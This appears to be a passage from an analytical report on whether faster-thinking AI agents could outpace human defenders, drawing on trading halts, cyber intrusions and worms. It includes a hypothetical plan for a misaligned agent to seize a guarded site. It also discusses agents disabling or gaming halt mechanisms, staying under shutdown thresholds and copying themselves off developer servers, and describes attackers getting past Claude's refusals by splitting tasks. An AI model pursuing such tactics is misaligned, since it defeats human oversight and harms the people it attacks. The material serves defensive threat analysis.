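How long it takes to persuade someone depends on the request. A caller who poses as a locked-out employee may get a new password in ten minutes, but an official may need months of acquaintance before agreeing to betray a government. Favaro and Clark point out that nobody can turn a stranger into an old friend over a weekend. Even a willing listener needs time to absorb an argument. At 250 words a minute, a minister takes 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word report that a fast agent wrote in ten seconds.

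### More code, few more releases

Software developers have adopted AI agents earlier than most professions, so their work shows what happens when one stage speeds up and later stages do not. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. The tools raised the number of commits, which are recorded bundles of code changes, by up to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of software releases rose by only 30%.

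The figures for commits and releases are not entirely comparable. The 180% rise in commits includes work by unsupervised agents. The researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents could not publish a release themselves. For agents that worked alongside a developer, commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%, so the gap remains without the unsupervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company now has Claude review every proposed change. When it ran the automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Delegation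 can therefore relieve a bottleneck in human judgement, provided the machine's judgement is good enough.

GitHub counts measure throughput, so they can't show how long any one program took to write and release. Like the adoption statistics, they describe defenders better than attackers. A company that fixes a security flaw has to review, test and distribute the fix, and its customers then have to install it.

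### Which activities speed up

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization, call this uneven change *asymmetric acceleration*. They argue that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but if technology speeds up and people do not, the effect is the same as slowing people down. They compare a century of technological change in ten years to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

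AI will probably speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, because researchers in these fields can make progress by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development will probably speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Human learning and conversation are also hard to speed up, as are institutions with fixed timetables.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics can make up for slow ones in medicine. But the time an attack takes is the total of its steps, so an attacker who needs one slow experiment must wait for its result, even if every other part of the plan takes seconds. Fast progress in other fields helps only if it leads to a plan that doesn't need the experiment.

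### A plan in five steps

Suppose an agent wants to take control of a guarded site. Its plan has five steps, each of which depends on the one before. A human attacker would need 48 hours to complete them, with 38 hours spent thinking and 10 spent on a series of conversations and a drive.

| Step | Main activity | Speed ratio 1 (h) | Speed ratio 10 (h) | Speed ratio 100 (h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
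| Study the site and choose a plan | Thinking | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Persuade an insider to help | Conversation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Write the software | Thinking | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Bring equipment by road | Transport | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Work out the final moves | Thinking | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 48 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Speedup of the whole plan | | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 saves 34 hours. Raising it from 10 to 100 saves less than 3.5 hours, and all further increases together can save only 23 minutes. The plan can't take less than 10 hours, so its speedup can't exceed a factor of 4.8.

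Whether the later savings matter depends on how quickly the defender responds. If the defender notices the first step and needs 12 hours to respond, the agent needs a ratio above 19 to win, so an agent with a ratio of 10 loses and one with a ratio of 100 wins. A ratio of 8 is enough if the defender needs 15 hours, but no ratio is enough if the defender needs only 9.

### Working around the slow steps

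These totals assume that the agent keeps the same plan however fast it thinks. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) questioned a similar assumption, writing that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger problem and wait about as long as before. His laboratory ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors at 1,016 to 1,021 times the speed of a single processor, because the processors could share nearly all the extra work.

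An agent can also use spare time to take on a bigger problem by thinking harder about its plan. At a speed ratio of 100, the seven-hour drive gives it the equivalent of 700 hours of human thought. If it needs that much thought anyway, the drive adds little delay. But the defender's deadline stays the same, so the extra thought helps most when it leads to a shorter plan.

Replacing a physical test with a simulation can shorten a plan. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect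 simulations to replace many experiments in materials science, robotics and even the social sciences.

A simulation's accuracy is limited by its data. An agent could estimate a truck's journey time from maps and traffic reports, but it would have much less data for predicting whether a particular insider will keep a secret. To find out, it might have to approach the insider, which is the slow and risky step the simulation was meant to avoid.

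The agent can also do several things at once. If the truck can leave as soon as the agent has chosen a plan, the drive overlaps with the conversations and the programming. The plan then takes 9.4 hours at a ratio of 10, less than the 10.4 hours an agent ten times faster needs when it does the steps in order. The truck can't leave that early if the insider first has to say what equipment to bring.

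Trying many options in parallel saves time too, but it increases the risk of discovery. Suppose the agent contacts ten insiders at once, and each has an even chance of agreeing to help and a one-in-ten chance of reporting the contact. At least one will almost certainly agree, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will report it.

Adding agents doesn't always produce more useful attempts, either. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found in experiments that larger teams gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps mostly had to be done in order. Even on highly parallel tasks, they fell well short of the gain that Amdahl's law allows. Trammell adds that copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

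Another way to use a wait is to guess the next step. Programming agents often sit idle while a test runs. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts the agent's next command and runs it early on a private copy of the files. The system keeps the result only if the agent then issues that command and the files the command read have not changed. On two sets of programming tasks, this made agents 1.31 and 1.35 times as fast.

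The system does not guess ahead when it can't undo the effects, such as when a command would send data over the network. Many important moves in a conflict are also irreversible. While an agent waits for the truck, it can draft a message for each possible outcome, but it can't send all of them and take back the wrong ones.

Better choices can also reduce the number of slow steps. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticized, came with a forecast that AI would eventually make AI research hundreds of times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups are possible only if almost every activity in research gets faster. The forecasters had already answered with an example in which running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. In that example, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace of research,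 because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

The critic replied that planners can't get around every bottleneck so easily, but conceded in the discussion that the objection came mainly from not realizing that the forecast's AI researchers were supposed to be far better than people at choosing experiments. An agent of human ability would have to think for longer to choose better experiments, and the chess results suggest that the benefit of extra time shrinks quickly.

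The most effective workaround is to use equipment already at the site. If the agent can take over suitable machines there, it doesn't need the truck. The five-step plan, with its steps done in order, then takes 6.8 hours instead of 13.8 at a ratio of 10, and 3.4 hours instead of 10.4 at a ratio of 100. Avoiding the truck saves seven hours at any thinking speed, but this is a larger share of the total time for a faster agent. A human attacker would still need 41 hours.

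Companies in a hurry save construction time by using existing buildings. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024 by moving into an existing factory building. An attacker could also save time by taking over someone else's machines, but this works only if the owner doesn't notice or can't switch them off.

### Conflicts with few slow steps

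Extra speed helps most when the target obeys electronic commands and the attacker does not need deliveries or anyone's consent. Electronic markets and computer networks come closest to meeting these conditions. Thinking and computing take up most of the time in such attacks, so a higher speed ratio keeps shortening them. The defender may also face some of the slow steps. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and that defenders' main difficulty is now repairing them fast enough.

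Seizing an existing organization takes longer, because soldiers have to travel and officials have to decide whom to obey. But these steps may take only hours, and a government may need as long to respond. A modest speed ratio could decide such a contest, but as in the five-step plan, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 would add much less than raising it from 1 to 10.

Speed alone helps least when the attacker needs new factories, large stocks of weapons or legal recognition. If the slow steps take a year, cutting a month of planning to an hour still leaves a year in which people might notice. Such an attacker depends on secrecy, or on defenders who see what is happening and don't act.

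## Machine-speed markets and trading halts

Until the 1990s, people handled most trades in shares and futures, on trading floors or by telephone. Programs now handle nearly all of them, many too fast for any person to follow. Exchanges and regulators have dealt with trading programs faster than people for about two decades, and have had to find ways to stop them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

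On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The plunge began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, did at least a third of the E-mini trading.

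| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 14:32 | With shares already down about 2.5% on worries about Greek debt, a fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 14:32–14:41 | High-frequency traders absorb some of the selling and build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 14:41–14:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the price drops 3% in four minutes |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than before |
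| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 14:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reaches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

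*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders had behaved as they had on the previous three days. They did not cause the crash, but their usual behaviour did little to support prices once many others wanted to sell. Just before the pause, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market were worth $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's total.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so it probably helped by giving buy orders, many of them from other programs, time to accumulate. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told Congress that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while shares, which had no such rule, kept falling. The comparison is useful because it covers two markets in the same minute, but CME had an interest in crediting its own software, and the buyers might have come without the pause.

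Many firms' share-trading programs had switched off when prices moved too far, leaving almost nobody to trade with. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 levels, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

Understanding the crash took much longer than stopping it. The regulators published their main findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. American prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, until 2015. He had used software to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders' programs would react as if the price were about to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but he had been manipulating much faster trading programs for years. His case is a real example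 of the behavioral hacking that CNAS warned about, and it did not require superior speed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to lose more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

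Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete, and did not retest it. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders even after customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

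Senior staff at Knight saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. An internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, starting 89 minutes before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Knight spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while its router kept trading. It had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion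 of others.

If Knight lost money at an even rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Staff could have done that without understanding the fault, but they needed permission to stop first and investigate afterwards, or a machine that disconnected the router for them.

The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more, so Knight bore nearly all of its losses. It survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

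### Races won by microseconds

Suppose a seller in London is offering shares at £10.00 when news moves the price elsewhere to £10.02. The seller's program tries to cancel the offer while other firms' programs try to buy at the old price, and the first message to reach the exchange wins. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how often this happens, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out.

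They found 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The expert drone pilots who raced Swift took more than 20,000 times as long to react. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up a fifth of all trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. They estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

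Such a small lead wins the whole prize because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if several firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment, one of them comes first. In about 4% of races, the exchange's computers happened to process the winner's message first even though it arrived slightly after the loser's.

An exchange could remove most of the advantage of speed by collecting all orders that arrive within a tenth of a second and matching them together in an auction, in which the best price wins. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if an auction ended between the two traders' messages, about once in 10,000 races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

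This is the best evidence for Gwern's claim that a nanosecond's lead can win most of the trades, but that advantage depends on the rule. Acting first gives a similar advantage when an intruder and an account's owner both try to change its password, since the first to succeed locks the other out. The first order to reach a general has no such advantage over a conflicting one if the general can call the ministry before obeying either.

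The races also show that slower people can lose very little when they keep ownership of the assets and control of the rules. Aquilina and colleagues compare the cost of the races to a tax of about half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Trading overall has become cheaper since machines took over.

### How circuit breakers work

Stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the Black Monday crash of October 1987 (Money, *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?*). Circuit breakers are meant to prevent runs, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares these runs to the one on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. It calls circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs in securities markets but also "ill-understood and understudied".

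American rules halt trading across the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close, according to the official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 15:25 | From 15:25 to the close at 16:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

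According to the SEC, the lowest threshold for a trading halt on the day of the flash crash was a 10% fall in the Dow, so the Dow's 9% fall did not trigger one. Regulators tightened the thresholds in 2013 and switched to the S&P 500. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the American exchange IEX, explains that the broader index was a better basis for stopping shares and futures together.

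Individual shares have their own limits, called price bands, which for most large companies are set 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band like this would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a faster rule for futures, pauses a contract when its price moves too far within a set time.

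Circuit breakers are a narrow form of delegation because the machine can only stop trading. A false alarm therefore interrupts business for only a few minutes. The defender can detect a problem, decide on a halt and carry it out in almost no time.

Both agents and people can keep thinking during a halt, however. In a 15-minute halt, an agent with a speed ratio of 100 can do the equivalent of 25 hours of human thinking. The halt still helps people because the agent can't trade in that market until it ends, and because the chess results suggest that the agent's twenty-fifth hour of thinking helps it much less than the first 15 minutes help people.

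### Three tests, in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On the morning of 24 August 2015, price bands worsened the disruption to trading in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares and are themselves traded like shares. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. But almost half of the holdings had not started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices fell, and 1,278 halts followed. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

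Stopping one part of a system can leave the parts that depend on it without information they need. Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that the firms that normally offer to buy and sell had often stayed out of the auctions held to restart trading, which led to further halts. This is from *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

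China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the country's main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index hit both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly, before the market closed for the day.

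American shares triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, but never fell by 13%. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after the halts, but that people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The exchanges' own review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

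### The magnet effect

China's experience suggests that a halt can hasten the fall it is meant to stop. When the market is down 6%, an investor who may need cash within the hour is safer selling now, because a halt at 7% could leave them unable to sell. Enough such sales push the fall to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave an early theoretical account, in which traders act sooner than they otherwise would and make prices more volatile.

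*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors trade to share risk, with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, as prices approach the threshold for a halt, investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell some of them because they know they won't be able to sell during the halt. This makes prices swing more widely, makes large falls more likely than large rises, and causes trading to surge.

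Wider swings make the halt more likely. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold and typically moves by 1% in the time left before the close. If it moves at random, it has about a 32% chance of touching the threshold. If the approaching halt raises the typical move to 1.5%, the chance is about 50%.

Chen and colleagues also tested their predictions on market data and found support for them. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that in March 2020 traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts. The WFE represents exchanges, which operate the breakers, and its evidence comes from only four halts in one crisis. The two results are partly compatible, because prices can swing more widely when traders hold back and leave fewer orders in the market. In Chen and colleagues' model, breakers can raise or lower investors' welfare, and the paper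 does not conclude that they are harmful overall.

A fast opponent can plan around a rule that everyone knows in advance. An agent that expected a shutdown at a certain level of suspicious activity might stay just below that level, or do everything it could in the last seconds before crossing it.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade on many exchanges around the world, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell by more than 10%. Many traders had borrowed heavily. Someone who holds $10,000 of bitcoin with $1,000 of their own money loses that $1,000 when the price falls 10%, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before that point. Those sales push the price down further and trigger more forced sales.

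The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions forcibly closed within 24 hours, most of them in a much shorter period. Some exchanges ran out of losing traders' money and also closed winning traders' positions. Binance, the largest exchange, later compensated some customers, but it could not reverse what had happened on other exchanges.

A single exchange would have gained little by halting, because its customers would have been unable to trade there while prices fell on other exchanges. Subrahmanyam's theory covers a related case, in which traders who expect a halt in the main market move to a smaller one, and the volatility moves with them. Still, the crash doesn't prove that a common halt would have prevented the losses, because crypto traders also borrow far more than most stock investors.

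### The sell-off of November 2026

Investors sold technology shares heavily on 5 November 2026 over fears about AI spending. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), but the American circuit breaker, which halts trading, tracks the S&P 500, and trading continued until the close. Individual investors bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes (International Business Times, *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed*, 2026).

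In Seoul the next morning, the main index fell more than 8% within three minutes of the opening, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Shortly after trading resumed, the exchange also curbed sales by programs, as Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported. This measure slows automated trading but still lets people trade. The exchange also used it on 23 November, when it suspended program sell orders for five minutes, according to 金融界's *触发熔断，亚太股市上演黑色星期一* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

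On 23 November the index was about 6% lower than at the halt on 6 November. The halts had given people time to think, but investors still wanted to sell. These were also fairly easy tests of trading halts, because the news behind the falls took days to unfold and nobody was trying to defeat the rules.

### Where else a halt could work

Trading halts work because almost every trade in a listed share passes through venues that the authorities control, so the authorities can stop them all with one order. Mistakes can also be reversed for a while. In 2010, money and shares changed hands three working days after an American trade, and the exchanges cancelled the worst flash-crash trades long before then. The wait is now one day.

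Other domains have some of these features.

| Domain | Who can halt activity | What they can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed shares and futures | Exchanges and regulators | Clearly mistaken trades, if they act quickly |
| Payments between banks | Central banks and the banks involved | Payments the receiving bank still holds and agrees to return |
| AI agents on a company's servers | The company | Little of what the agents have already done elsewhere |
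| Electricity grids | Grid operators | Switching, but not damage to equipment |
| The internet as a whole | Nobody | Almost nothing, since nobody can recall copied data |
| War | Nobody | Almost nothing |

Stolen money can be hard to recover once it leaves the bank that could have blocked the payment. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 orders to move almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank blocked 30 of them. Of the $101 million that got through, a bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million, but most of the $81 million sent to the Philippines disappeared through casinos. The thieves worked at human speed and chose a weekend, when the two central banks would have trouble reaching each other.

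The most promising place to halt misaligned agents is the company that runs them. An agent on its developer's servers needs those servers for every token it writes, and the developer could set automatic limits like those Knight Capital lacked. These limits would no longer work on an agent that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

Trading firms want the exchange to reopen the next day, so they have little reason to attack it. A misaligned agent might disable the mechanism that halts trading before doing anything else, choose a route that avoids it, or trigger it on purpose. Freezing a country's payments for a day could help an attacker as much as stealing the money.

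## Cyber intrusions: attacker speed against defender response

Each organization has to find and remove intruders on its own network, because nobody can halt the whole internet the way an exchange halts trading. Security companies publish yearly figures on how quickly intruders move and how long defenders take to notice them.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in software reachable from the internet. This usually gives them access to one computer or one ordinary account. From there they explore the network, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine until they control an account that can administer everything. They can then do the most damage, for example by encrypting every computer and demanding a ransom.

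*Breakout time* is the time from an intruder's first access to their move to a second machine. *Dwell time* runs from first access until the intruder is detected. *Time to detect* also ends at detection but starts at the intruder's first detectable act, so it can be much shorter than dwell time. *Time to contain* runs from detection until the intruder can no longer reach anything. The table shows all four on the timeline of a hypothetical ransomware attack.

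| Hours since first access | Event | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | The intruder logs in with a stolen password, which looks normal | |
| 0:20 | The intruder collects more passwords, and security software raises an alert | First detectable act |
| 0:29 | The intruder reaches a second machine | Breakout time: 29 minutes |
| 2:20 | An analyst reads the alert and recognizes an intrusion | Dwell time: 2 h 20 min; time to detect: 2 h |
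| 5:00 | The intruder starts encrypting the whole network | Point of no return |
| 8:20 | Staff lock the last stolen account | Time to contain: 6 h |

The attack takes 4 hours and 40 minutes from the first detectable act, and the response takes 8 hours. Even instant detection would not stop the attack in time, because containment alone takes 6 hours. Breakout matters because disconnecting a single computer no longer ends the intrusion after that, but it is not the point of no return here.

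### Minutes to move, weeks to notice

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time of criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes, and its comparison with the previous year implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another case, the intruder began taking data out of the network within four minutes of first access.

Defenders typically take days to detect an intruder. In 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before being detected) rose from 11 days to 14 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes a stealthy backdoor that went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Organizations commonly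 delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they can't find out how the intruder got in.

Fourteen days is almost 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The figures come from different sets of cases, but the gap is too wide for that to affect the conclusion. A human attacker already has enough time against a company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder, so thinking 100 times faster would not change who wins. Extra speed decides the outcome only against defenders who respond within hours or minutes.

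After detecting a breach, defenders still need time to contain it. In IBM's annual study, organizations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM's figure is much higher than Mandiant's partly because it includes containment, and partly because it is a mean, which a few very long intrusions raise far more than they would a median like Mandiant's.

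Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and finds that 31% began with a software flaw. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations put more work into fixing these flaws in 2025 but still fell behind attackers. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, a week before the vendor releases a fix.

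The largest speedup in these figures came from better planning rather than faster thinking. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and pass the access to a second group. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a roughly 1,300-fold speedup. The first group used to sell the access on an underground market after the break-in, but now it installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

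### How a vendor's cases can mislead

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to a second. CrowdStrike's average leaves out intrusions that defenders stop on the first computer and those that its software and analysts don't notice.

Suppose 50 intruders break out in 10 minutes and another 50 take 10 hours. If CrowdStrike detects 80% of the fast intrusions, because they are noisier, and only 20% of the slow ones, its sample contains 40 fast and 10 slow intrusions. The average breakout time in the sample is 128 minutes, but the true average is 305 minutes. CrowdStrike also sells faster detection, and it concludes in its announcement that "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win."

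Mandiant's figures have a different bias, because clients call it in for serious cases. The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, which could raise the median dwell time even if no defender became slower.

A short dwell time does not always mean that the defender did well. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers themselves informed the victim, usually because they wanted to be paid. In those cases, the dwell time ended when the attack was complete. If ransomware groups worked twice as fast, dwell times would fall and detection would seem to have improved.

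### What self-spreading code achieved

The fastest attacks on record used *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins on his blog, MalwareTech, traces such attacks back to the Morris worm of 1988, which infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours.

In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The spread slowed as its copies clogged the networks they travelled through, but the worm still reached nearly all of its roughly 75,000 targets in just under ten minutes, too little time for human defenders to stop it.

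The Slammer worm spread before defenders could stop it, but its victims could recover from the damage. It put thousands of cash machines out of action, delayed flights and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper. It carried no instructions to steal or delete anything, and it existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Network operators blocked the worm's traffic within hours, and most services were back within a day or so.

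WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread in May 2017. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address that same day, which turned out to activate a kill switch that stopped copies from encrypting files. His blog, MalwareTech, estimates that the worm reached 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. One person working at human speed prevented most of the damage because the worm could not change its own design in response.

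NotPetya, released by Russian military intelligence the following month, did much more lasting harm. It disabled the network of a large Ukrainian bank in about 45 seconds. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The company could rebuild its network directory only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline, which kept its copy intact. The US government estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

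NotPetya's 45 seconds followed a long preparation. The attackers had broken into a company that made Ukrainian tax software and had been hiding a backdoor in its updates since April, more than two months before they released the worm by the same route. The defenders saw only the fast final stage of the attack.

NotPetya did enormous damage, but Ukraine's government kept working and Russia won no concessions. The worm also spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, because nobody could control it after its release. An attacker who wanted to hold power would have needed to follow up while the victims were in disarray, and the NotPetya attack included no such follow-up.

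### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

An AI agent can choose its next move based on what it finds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the operators broke it into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing their clients' security.

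The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account. At peak activity, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

Requests per second measure throughput across the several targets the AI was working on at once, and individual stages still took hours. In Anthropic's examples, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the result. Extracting a database took two to six hours of AI work and 5 to 20 minutes of review. At the top of these ranges, the two stages total ten hours of AI work and 30 minutes of review, so removing the review would have shortened them by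 less than 5%. A misaligned agent that needed no approval would therefore have gained little speed, unless the operators were often away from their desks.

Claude's errors also slowed the campaign. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning victims. Those ten days were part of the response, and Anthropic gives no start date for the activity, so the time to detection can't be calculated. The campaign does show that an AI's developer can notice an attack and cut off the attackers' access to its model, but attackers who run a model on their own computers avoid that check.

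### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

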